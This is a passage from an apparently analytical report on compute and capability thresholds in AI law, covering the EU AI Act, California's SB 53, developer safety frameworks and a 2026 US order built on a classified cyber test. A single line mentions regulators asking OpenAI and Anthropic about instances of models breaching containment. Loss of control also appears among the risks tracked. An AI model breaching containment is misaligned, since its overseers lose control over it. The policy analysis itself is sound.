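Distillation produces the same kind of error faster, because the student model inherits capability from the operations spent training its teacher. Harned describes a student that is nearly as capable as its teacher but stays under 10^25 operations because it is smaller. He thinks using distillation to avoid the threshold might still fail in Europe, where the AI Act also lets benchmarks and other indicators count towards a model's classification. The American state laws do not. New York's RAISE Act at first covered distilled models, but the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* reports that amendments in March 2026 replaced that provision with California's wording. The gap matters most when different companies develop the student and the teacher, because SB 53 already requires a large developer that distils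 its own covered model to have a safety framework.

California and the EU both count the operations used in post-training, meaning everything a developer does to a model after the first large run. But one operation late in training can now add as much capability as many early ones, so the total can understate how capable a model is.

OpenAI's models are the best-known case. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each GPT model had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations of pre-training to continue the trend. Instead, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, while outperforming it on useful tasks such as coding and search.

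Epoch AI explains how a model could fall below a compute threshold without being less capable. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed the techniques behind "reasoning" models, which made additional post-training far more productive. With these techniques, a developer could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. Suppose a company used 10^26 operations for pre-training and 10^24 for post-training, a total of 1.01 × 10^26, which is just over the US threshold. With the new techniques, it could match that performance with 10^25 and 10^24, a total of 1.1 × 10^25. The total would fall by about nine-tenths even if the company counted every operation correctly.

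The tenfold figure is rough and varies between benchmarks. The comparison also covers only the final training runs. Including experiments, OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5, since its spending on research compute was estimated at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI expected the reversal to be temporary, because developers were increasing post-training compute so quickly that it would soon make up much of the total, and further gains would then require larger totals again. GPT-5 is therefore good evidence that compute can put two successive models from one company in the wrong order, but weak evidence that compute has stopped mattering.

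The strongest open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, may fall below both the EU and American compute thresholds. *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2, both from 2025, were each pre-trained with about 3 × 10^24 operations. That is less than a third of the EU threshold and about 3% of the American one. The post puts this at 100 to 200 times less than OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which implies 3 to 6 × 10^26 operations for that model. These are one forum writer's estimates and leave out post-training. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* says that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available in under a year, on open models that run on a personal computer. A threshold that catches the first model with a dangerous capability may therefore give the authorities only about a year's warning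 before uncovered models have it too.

### Compute spent on answering

A user can also get more out of a model by having it write out intermediate steps before answering, or by having it attempt a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. Suppose a model solves a task in 5% of attempts. If the attempts are independent and the user can recognise a correct one, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. The extra attempts add to the compute used to run the model, but its training compute stays the same.

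Extra computation at the time of use helps most where results are easy to check. Someone looking for a flaw in software can run each attempted exploit and see whether it works, whereas someone designing a pathogen would need a laboratory to test each design. The extra computation is therefore likely to make a training threshold miss more models in cybersecurity than in biology.

*Beyond Training* suggests, without a measured case, that a capability which takes 10^26 training operations when a model answers once might take only 10^24 if the model can sample repeatedly and reason at length. None of the EU and US thresholds it surveys counts the operations a model uses to answer. Counting them would be awkward, because the developer of an open-weight model does not know how much compute its users will use. Testers can allow for this compute more easily, by giving the model a large amount of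 it during the test.

Users can also give a model information it never saw in training. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) points out that people can put whole books or sensitive biological data into a model's input, and that tools for searching outside sources add capability with little or no training compute.

### Small biological models

Hooker uses the Biden order's separate threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models to show both kinds of error. The protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded it about sixfold, and several others were within a factor of ten of it, yet none seemed to pose a clearly different risk from earlier models. The order applied this threshold only to models trained mainly on biological sequences, so a developer could avoid it by keeping such data below half of the training data. Galactica-120B, which can work with biological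 sequences among other things, would probably not have counted as biological for that reason.

The order's revocation removed the separate threshold, and none of the later laws and bills compared earlier has one. A model like xTrimoPGLM, trained with about 6 × 10^23 operations, is now about 170 times below the US threshold. It is also too specialised to count easily as a general-purpose model. Lowering the general threshold enough to cover it would also cover hundreds of ordinary language models.

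### Models caught needlessly

Some large models are no better than smaller ones. According to an Epoch AI analyst quoted in Transformer, OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Epoch AI also mentions Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which took more than three times the compute of GPT-4 but did not clearly beat its competitors. Hooker adds that models need extra compute for each language they cover, so a threshold treats a developer that serves more languages as if it were building something more dangerous.

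Critics worry more that a rule meant for a handful of models could soon apply to hundreds. They draw on forecasts in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The first model its researchers estimated to have passed 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. For each of three scenarios, the researchers projected the size of each year's largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time, then assumed that other models would be distributed below it in about the same pattern as between 2010 and 2024.

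| Scenario | Hardware for the largest run in 2030 | New models near the frontier in 2030 | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 11 | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | about 80 | 528 |

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues that the compute threshold has drifted from its purpose, and cites Epoch AI's median figures without the range. Epoch AI stresses that it counted only publicly known models that were historically notable, highly cited or state of the art, and that it treated a base model and its fine-tuned versions as one model. A law that counted each version separately would cover more models. The number of companies with duties may be smaller than the number of models, since one company may train many of them. Epoch AI listed forecasting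 the number of developers as future work.

A forecast of how many models a threshold will cover is also not a forecast of how many it will cover needlessly. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a model trained with 10^26 operations at the start of 2030 would match one that would have taken 2.4 × 10^28 at the start of 2025, far more than any model had used by then. If efficiency improves 1.6-fold a year, the equivalent is about 10^27. Many of the 235 models in the median forecast could therefore be more capable than GPT-4.5. Covering them would be needless only if models that capable had proved harmless by then, or if society had learned to cope with them.

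A legislator who worries about dangerous capabilities spreading to smaller models should lower the compute threshold each year, while one who wants to cover only the leading few developers should raise it.

### Training just under the line

Hyperdimensional's newsletter article *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that a threshold gives companies another reason, besides saving money, to use less compute. Heim and Koessler reply in general terms that using less training compute produces a weaker model. How much weaker depends on how far a company has to cut compute to stay under the threshold.

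Bramling's second model used 1.1 × 10^25 operations by the Commission's count, so cutting the total by a tenth would take it below the EU line. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the company would lose about as much capability as the industry gains in a month, and it would avoid the EU's systemic-risk duties. A company planning 3 × 10^26 operations would have to give up two-thirds of its compute to stay under the American line, which is a full year of progress at the same rate. Few leading developers would accept that to avoid publishing reports. Gaming is therefore most likely among companies whose plans already put them near a line, and more likely in Europe than in California, where small developers have lighter duties that are hardly worth avoiding.

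### Hooker's case against the thresholds

Sara Hooker published the most thorough critique of compute thresholds in July 2024, when she led Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI company Cohere. Her examples include Cohere's own model, Command R. She concludes that the thresholds, as governments have written them, are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

Sara Hooker points out that small models can outperform much larger ones. Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters, does worse than Llama-3 8B, a 2024 model with 8 billion. Aya 23 8B easily beats BLOOM 176B, though it has only 4.5% as many parameters. Among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters on a public leaderboard, the average of the best daily scores rose from 38.59% to 77.15% in two years. Hooker attributes such gains to cleaner data, instruction training, learning from larger models and other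 techniques that add few operations. A new architecture could change the relationship between size and performance again and make any chosen compute threshold irrelevant.

Hooker then argues that nobody can predict which capabilities appear at which scale. Scaling laws reliably predict only a model's pre-training loss, and researchers often fit them to fewer than 100 models. Some abilities improve predictably with compute, as code generation has across ten orders of magnitude, but others improve erratically. Legislators need predictions several years ahead, where these methods are least accurate. She found no justification in any of the policies for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over a higher or lower number.

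She also objects that two models with the same compute total get the same treatment even if one has had extensive safety training and the other none. She adds that governments had not specified how to count the operations, although the Commission has since answered many of those questions. Her last objection is that almost no model in use in 2024 met the thresholds, so they addressed hypothetical future harms while existing models were already producing toxic text and leaking private data. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a shorter version of the critique for policymakers, lists the diversion of safety staff from near-term risks as a likely consequence.

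A fixed cut-off works for measures such as birth weight, where the distribution is stable and roughly bell-shaped, but training compute is heavily skewed and changes every year. Hooker would instead rank each year's models on an index that combines several measures, including benchmarks for the specific risks that worry governments, and give extra scrutiny to the top 5–10%. Officials could rank biological and general-purpose models separately. The EU already uses a relative threshold for the risk of poverty, which it defines as income below 60% of the median.

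Her size comparisons are weaker evidence than they look because they compare parameters rather than training operations. By the formula 6 × P × D, a model with a twentieth of the parameters takes as much compute if it is trained on twenty times as many tokens. The pairs also come from different years, so they are better evidence that a fixed threshold goes out of date than that compute fails to separate models trained at the same time with the same methods. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 support her argument better than the models she had available.

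Her percentile rule would never become obsolete, but as with a definition tied to the state of the art, Bramling could not tell before training whether the rule covered it. If the number of released models rose from 1,000 to 10,000, mostly because of small ones, the top 5% would grow from 50 to 500, regardless of how dangerous those models were. Somebody would also have to run the benchmarks on every model to produce the ranking.

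### A filter that can be revised

In their reply to Hooker, Heim and Koessler accept that her essay identifies real challenges but think it misunderstands what the thresholds are for. In their view, most AI rules, such as those on copyright and privacy, should not depend on compute, and a threshold should only select models for closer examination. They compare this with the US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological risk assessments, which first check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and go further only if it does.

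They also expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual, leaving regulators time to adjust. Within months of their paper, new post-training techniques cut the pre-training needed for a given performance by a factor of about ten, faster than a yearly review could easily follow.

Transformer describes how a threshold might be revised. Leading models tend to arrive in waves of similar capability, so a government could set the line above GPT-4's compute and below the amount everyone expected for GPT-5. It would test any model above the line, and raise the line if the tests found nothing dangerous. This example, written in 2024, proved wrong. A line at 7 × 10^26, well below the 10^27 of the old trend, would have missed GPT-5 if the forum estimate for GPT-4.5 is right. Transformer anticipates part of the problem when it discusses OpenAI's early reasoning model o1, and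 suggests also counting the compute used for reinforcement learning or for answering. It treats hidden training runs as a smaller concern, because a company willing to spend hundreds of millions on a model would be taking a large risk by lying to the government about it.

Revising a threshold also requires agreeing on why. Heim and Koessler cite improving algorithms as a reason to lower it. Their reasons to raise it include evidence that covered models are harmless and the entry of small companies that cannot easily bear the burden. Transformer expressly leaves open whether the threshold should rise or fall in the long term. The Center for Data Innovation would avoid the choice by having a federal agency maintain a definition based on dangerous capabilities, but that brings back the measurement problem that led lawmakers to use compute.

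When compute serves as a first filter, later tests can correct only one of the two kinds of error. If the threshold catches Heron, tests can show that Heron is harmless and the regulator can leave it alone. But if the threshold misses Wren, no test takes place and the regulator doesn't learn of the mistake. This is a reason to set the threshold low, though how low depends on the burden that crossing it imposes.

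### When the duty is to report and when it is to withhold

Let p be the probability that a model just above the line is dangerous. Let F be the cost of placing the duty on a harmless model, and M the expected loss from failing to place it on a dangerous one. The duty is worth imposing if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as

p > F / (F + M).

How high p must be to justify a duty depends on what the duty requires, as some invented figures show. Suppose a report costs $200,000 in staff time, and reading it gives officials a 1-in-50 chance of averting a $1 billion disaster. M is then $20 million, and the duty makes sense if p is above about 1%. Now suppose the duty is to withhold the model from release. This costs the developer and its customers $300 million if the model is harmless and prevents the whole $1 billion loss if it is dangerous. That duty makes sense only if p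 is above about 23%.

If a new model was trained with 10^26 operations, a cautious official might conclude that it has a 1% chance of being dangerous, especially if nobody has tested a model that large. Concluding that the chance is 23% would require evidence about the model itself. This is the reasoning behind Heim and Koessler's rule that crude proxies should trigger cheap and provisional duties and that stricter duties need higher thresholds.

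The result depends heavily on how much harm the disaster would cause. If the harm would be $100 billion instead of $1 billion, a 0.3% chance of disaster is enough to justify withholding the model. Someone who expects losses on that scale can therefore defend blocking a release on evidence as weak as a compute total, and for them the worse error is to miss a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. Much of the disagreement about thresholds comes from different estimates of the harm, which counting operations more accurately would not settle.

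For a reporting duty, covering a model needlessly is a less serious error than missing a dangerous one, but the cost adds up. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 operations by May 2025. If the EU and the American states had required a $200,000 report on each, the total would have been about $65 million, less than the cost of compute for a single training run of 10^26 operations at Heim and Koessler's prices. Small developers with nothing dangerous to report would have paid much of this, and officials would have had to find the few models that mattered among more than 300 reports.

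## Laws that use compute for scope and capabilities for duties

The frontier laws now in force use compute as a first filter and let capabilities decide some of the duties, much as Heim and Koessler proposed. In the EU, the legal test for the strictest category is capability, and training with 10^25 operations only creates a *rebuttable presumption* that a model belongs in that category, which holds unless the developer proves otherwise. In California, a threshold of 10^26 operations determines which developers the law covers. Each large developer then writes and publishes its own capability thresholds and has to act on them.

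### The EU's capability test

The AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as amended to July 2026, a model enters this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", evaluated with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

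This structure came out of the negotiations that followed the release of ChatGPT. Lenhart, Adams and colleagues report that the European Parliament wanted public disclosures for all foundation models, while the Council, which represents the member states, preferred self-regulation through a code of conduct. The Commission proposed tiers, with more duties for models that had high-impact capabilities. The final Act has both tiers and a code of practice.

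Because "high-impact" means matching or exceeding the most advanced models, the test compares models with each other and does not directly measure whether any of them is dangerous. A model that equalled the best of 2024 would fall well short of the best in December 2026, even with its capabilities unchanged. The Act also does not specify how close a model must come to "match" the leaders, or on which benchmarks. Lenhart and colleagues criticise a related phrase, which limits systemic risk to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Older systems also discriminate and manipulate users, so it is unclear whether discrimination and manipulation count.

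The presumption usually avoids these questions, because the Commission does not have to show that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is highly capable. The capability test still applies below that line. Bramling's first model, trained with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, is not presumed to be highly capable, but if tests showed that it matched the leading models, it would meet the legal condition and Bramling would have to notify the Commission. No American frontier law covers a model in this way. The weakness is that Bramling would have to reach this conclusion against its own interest, with no official list of benchmarks to prompt it.

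### Notification and rebuttal

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the capability condition or learning that they will meet it.

With its notification, the developer may present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the model stays in the systemic-risk category. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer and does not suspend the developer's duties while the Commission decides.

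Heron, the hypothetical model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and turned out weak, is the obvious candidate for a rebuttal, but the timing works against its developer. The notification is due when the developer knows that the run will pass 10^25 operations, before there is a model to test. The developer could only forecast that Heron will be weak, and a company is unlikely to say that about a run it is about to pay for. Article 52 provides no second opportunity to argue once the test results are in, though the Commission could presumably choose to listen.

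It is also unclear what the developer has to prove. The Center for Data Innovation describes the rebuttal as showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced models, which Heron's developer could easily do after training. The wording of Article 52 better fits a different argument, since it refers to a model that "meets that requirement" and yet poses no systemic risk. On that reading, the developer concedes that its model is highly capable and has to explain why it still poses no such risk.

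### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also place a model in the category by its own decision, using the criteria in Annex XIII (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a reference site for the Act). Three concern how the developer built the model: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data, and the training compute, which the Commission may also infer from cost, time or energy use. A fourth covers the kinds of input and output, such as biological sequences. A fifth covers benchmarks and evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, its autonomy and the tools it can use. The last two concern reach. One is the model's impact on the internal market, which is presumed to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, and the other is the number of registered end-users.

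The Annex does not rank these criteria, so the Commission could designate a widely used model with middling test scores. It could also designate a capable model trained with little compute, which a compute threshold alone would miss. A specialised protein model would still be hard to designate, because Article 51 covers only general-purpose models.

Designation deals with the problem of fair notice. The seven criteria are too loosely worded for a company to apply to itself, but Bramling learns its status from a decision addressed to it. The drawback is that the regulator has to find the model first.

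| Route into the EU category | What starts it | Who has to make the case | How a developer gets out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption | More than 10^25 operations | The developer, against classification | Arguments sent with the notification |
| Capability without the presumption | Evaluations show that the model matches the most advanced ones | The developer has to recognise it and notify | Arguments sent with the notification |
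| Designation | A Commission decision, on its own initiative or after an expert alert | The Commission, using Annex XIII | A request for reassessment |

Article 52 lets developers whose models the Commission has designated under Annex XIII request reassessment, but no earlier than six months after designation and only with objective, detailed and new reasons. It does not mention developers whose models were classified through the compute presumption, although they have a stronger claim to reassessment because the frontier may have moved far beyond their models.

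The Act relies on a scientific panel of independent experts to help find such models. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51. The alert must name a contact at the developer and describe the facts and reasons behind it. The implementing rules, copied in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), require a simple majority of the members, which is 31 votes for the 60 experts the Commission has recruited. "Reason to suspect" is a low standard of evidence, which suits a panel that may have seen only a published model and a few test results. An alert does not oblige the Commission to act.

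### What the EU had done by December 2026

The Commission appointed the panel in June 2026, ten months after the duties for the most advanced models began, so nobody could have issued an alert before then. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes a session on 23 November at which members were still defining the scope of their first work on evaluations, cyber risk and other subjects, and it mentions no alert. The panel had contributed questions to formal requests for information in which the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every instance of their models breaching containment.

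No designation under Annex XIII appears to have become public either. The Commission has focused on companies already in the category. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office prefers "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and keeps its formal powers for cases where these are not enough. Those powers, in force since 2 August 2026, include demanding access to a model for testing and having a model withdrawn from the market. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first formal requests for information to 29 August. Some concerned safety, security and independent evaluations, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

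The threshold has not changed. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, and lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons. Better algorithms would justify lowering the threshold, while more efficient hardware would justify raising it, because more ordinary models would exceed the current one.

Political pressure has been to raise the EU's 10^25 threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision together with a rebuttal mechanism, which suggests that they thought the existing mechanism inadequate. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold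 a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to changing the threshold. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes it as under review.

Work on the capability criteria has gone more slowly. According to the Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2025), a pool of experts worked from September 2024 to June 2025 on practical methods for deciding when a model might pose systemic risk, and the results informed the Commission's guidelines. But LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note from early 2026 that prioritised reviewing the compute threshold and set aside further work on systemic-risk criteria. The Act therefore includes a capability test, but in practice it still depends on the compute threshold, which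 was meant to be a proxy for capabilities.

An outdated threshold is a bigger burden than it looks. If the leading models are far beyond 10^25 FLOP, most models that newly cross the threshold are less capable than the leaders, and their developers have good grounds to rebut the presumption. Each rebuttal takes staff time at an enforcement body that LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) already described as under-resourced.

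### Thresholds that developers write

SB 53 requires a large developer's safety framework to explain how the company assesses its capability thresholds and applies safeguards based on the results. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

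The thresholds in these frameworks describe what a model would let somebody do. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels in each area of risk, "High" and "Critical". A model is High in biology if it could give meaningful help to a novice trying to make a known biological or chemical threat. It is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it also requires safeguards during development.

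Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones that could do far more damage.

The EU does something similar within its category of models with systemic risk. The Act gives developers of all these models the same basic duties, but the code of practice, which most of the relevant developers have signed, asks them to define risk tiers in terms of capabilities. At least one tier must be a level that the model has not yet reached. Unlike California, the code specifies the risks, which the Center for Data Innovation lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A Californian framework has to address catastrophic risk, but the company decides which capabilities to track. When OpenAI revised its own framework in April 2025, it stopped tracking persuasion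 as a category.

Neither system applies these capability thresholds to a model outside the law's scope. In California, no capability threshold would apply to Wren or to a model from the laboratory without products, whatever the model could do.

### Crossing a threshold as a precaution

The companies' decisions since 2025 show how such thresholds work when the tests are inconclusive.

| Date | Model | Decision | Basis given |
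|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Stricter safeguards against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | Could not clearly rule out that the model needed them |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | High in biology | Precaution |
| February 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity | Precaution |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | No final level yet | Could not rule out Critical in cybersecurity |
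| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | Declared before release |
| September 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | CB-1, not CB-2 | Judged below the higher threshold |

OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a browser and other tools, states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI applied the High safeguards anyway. It reasoned the same way about cyberattacks in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026). Reuters reported the warning about Critical for Astra on 7 August, and OpenAI declared the level 25 days later in *Path to Astra*. According to Axios, only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities.

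Developers applied several of these thresholds because they could not rule out that a model had reached them. Anthropic explained this reasoning most openly for Claude Opus 4, the first of its models for which it could not rule out the risk.

This standard reverses the effect of a weak test. Suppose Bramling had to apply safeguards only if a test proved that its model could help a novice make a pathogen. A short test with poor prompts would probably find nothing, which would work in Bramling's favour. If Bramling instead had to apply safeguards unless it could rule out that ability, it would still need them after the same test, and only thorough testing could remove the requirement. Much of the case against capability triggers in 2023 and 2024 was that failing to find a capability proved little, and a rule that requires developers to rule the capability out takes this into account.

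Requiring safeguards when a developer cannot rule out danger also makes sense on cost. Suppose filters and access checks would cost $30 million if the model were harmless and would prevent a loss of $1 billion if it were dangerous. By the earlier formula, F / (F + M), they are worthwhile if the probability of danger is above about 3%. When a developer can say only that its model is "probably not" dangerous, the probability is often higher than that. Withholding the model, at a cost of $300 million, is worthwhile only above about 23%, so being unable to rule out danger is a much weaker reason to withhold it.

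Assigning levels as a precaution makes them less informative. A model that has clearly passed a threshold gets the same label as one that might have passed it, so a regulator who sees "High" cannot tell the two apart. If tests keep lagging behind the models, every new release will be placed at the top level by default, and the threshold will no longer distinguish between them. The CB-2 decision on Claude Opus 5.5 shows why companies need at least one threshold that they can still rule out a model having passed. That decision matters more than the precautionary ones because it relieves the company of a burden, and an error would leave a dangerous model with too few safeguards.

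### Who sets the test and who marks it

Under SB 53, the same company chooses the threshold, designs the test, decides how hard to try to bring out the model's abilities, and grades the result. California penalises a developer for departing from its framework but sets no minimum for the thresholds in it. A careful company that writes precise thresholds therefore risks more liability than a careless one whose thresholds are so vague that nobody could prove it had crossed them.

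SB 53 does not require the exclusion standard either; OpenAI and Anthropic chose it. Another developer could write a framework that counts a threshold as crossed only when testers have demonstrated the capability beyond doubt, and California would hold the developer to that standard. OpenAI's 2025 framework also allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A company that uses such a clause has not broken its framework.

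The main reply is that publication constrains companies even where the law sets no standard. Journalists, rivals and legislators can compare one framework with another, and a company that raises a threshold just before releasing a model has to explain why in public. The Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53 by Ziosi and others defends the law as a way to produce evidence. Because companies hold most of the technical expertise, the law lets them design and disclose their practices, and government bodies then verify their claims. Bommasani and colleagues had proposed this "trust but verify" approach in the California report, with third-party evaluations and whistleblower protections as checks.

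The record since 2025 gives this reply some support. Companies that wanted to avoid burdens would have been unlikely to declare thresholds crossed without proof, as OpenAI did twice before Astra. But outsiders can see only the crossings that a company declares, so they could not tell from the public record if a developer had wrongly concluded that its model was below a threshold. The evidence also comes from two companies under close scrutiny, so it is a weak guide to how the next ten would behave.

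These laws rely more on trusting companies than on verifying what they do. The Carnegie report says that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluation and assessment. Illinois requires independent audits, as the federal drafts would, and an auditor can catch a company that skipped a promised test or misreported a result. But an auditor who checks only whether the company followed its framework will still pass a framework whose thresholds are too high. California's maximum penalty is also modest. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, $1 million per violation is 0.01% of revenue, while the EU's maximum of 3% would be $300 million.

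The European Commission is in a stronger position than California because it can test a model itself. A 2026 Commission regulation sets out how it can obtain access to a model and involve independent experts. These powers help more with grading tests than with designing them, since an evaluator who arrives after training may not know which internal versions were most capable or which tests the company tried and dropped.

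The AI Office is considering "embedded" evaluation, in which independent outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's internal models, staff and documents over an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* announces an online workshop on the subject for January 2027. Embedded evaluators could judge whether a developer had tried hard enough to find a dangerous ability, which neither a published framework nor a compliance audit reveals. The AI Office's questions to experts include who would be qualified to do this work, whether a regulator should grade the evaluators, and on what grounds a developer could delay or redact their findings.

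## The 2026 US order that designates models by a classified capability test

In California and the EU, developers run most of the capability tests on which their own duties depend. Under US Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, government officials instead measure a model's ability at cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and the head of an intelligence agency decides whether it is a "covered frontier model". The order contains no compute figure. The test is classified, so most developers cannot find out what it measures or what score matters.

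### From test to early access

According to the text in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), section 3 gave the Treasury, War (Defense) and Homeland Security departments 60 days, until 1 August, to build the system. It has six steps:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmarking process to assess the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models.
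2. They determine the threshold at which a model should become a covered frontier model.
3. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, makes the determination after consulting White House and cybersecurity officials.
4. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still developing qualifies.
5. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
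6. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations running critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

Step 3 is ambiguous. The order assigns "such a determination" to the NSA Director just after a sentence about determining the threshold, so the phrase could mean setting the threshold, judging a particular model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as both, and objects that one official sets the standard and applies it, with nobody outside to catch errors.

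Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days end with release to trusted partners, not to the public. If Bramling gave officials a model on 1 March, it could pass the model to partners on 31 March, but the order sets no date for public release. The order also does not define "trusted partner".

Every step is optional for the developer. Section 3(c) rules out reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, and under section 5(c) the order creates no right enforceable against the government. Designation is therefore not strictly a legal trigger, because it imposes no obligation.

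The test could avoid both errors of a compute threshold. Heron, the invented model that is large but weak, would presumably not meet it, while the small but strong Wren could meet it if it were good at hacking. But unlike the Biden order's definition, the 2026 test covers only cyber ability, so a model that could help design a pathogen but not break into a computer would not meet it.

### Mythos and the abandoned signing

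The order followed Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic first gave the model to selected partners so that they could repair their systems before others had access to it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Mondaq names OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as a second cause, and describes both models as able to find and exploit serious software flaws at scale without human help. The order does not explain why it contains no compute figure. Officials were probably reacting to one specific ability, which a compute figure would have measured poorly.

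The May draft asked for access up to 90 days before release. Trump called off the signing after technology executives had assembled at the White House, according to Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that he did not want the government to slow innovation. The version he signed in June cut the period to 30 days. A LessWrong post, *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, welcomes the cut, arguing that 90 days is longer than a product cycle.

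After the signing, the White House stressed the order's limits, saying in a statement, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models" (PBS, *Trump signs executive order*). By late August the NSA seemed to want more and was seeking access to "all" AI models, according to a senior official quoted in DiMolfetta (2026), *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. The agency's deputy director would not name the companies taking part.

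### Restrictions that came before the test

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which cut off public access to them. The department used its existing export powers, not the new order. De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the shutdown lasted nineteen days and that businesses using the models had no warning.

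OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 two weeks later, but only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said officials had asked for this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts these events and cites an Axios report that the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch on 8 July.

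| Date in 2026 | Model | What happened | Deadline for the classified test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Anthropic's Mythos and Fable | Export controls end public access | 50 days away |
| 26 June | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Limited launch at the government's request | 36 days away |
| 8 July | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Administration reportedly approves a broad launch | 24 days away |
| By early September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI submits the model for review | Passed |

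Officials thus restricted both companies' models before the test was due. They may have had an early version, but nobody has published evidence that they did. On the day of the GPT-5.6 launch, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval for a model as capable as Mythos.

Astra is the clearest known case of a review since the August deadline. Altman called the review "productive". Neither the government nor a company has to publish a result or acknowledge that a review took place, so it is impossible to compile a complete list of reviewed models from public sources.

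### Seven unpublished pages

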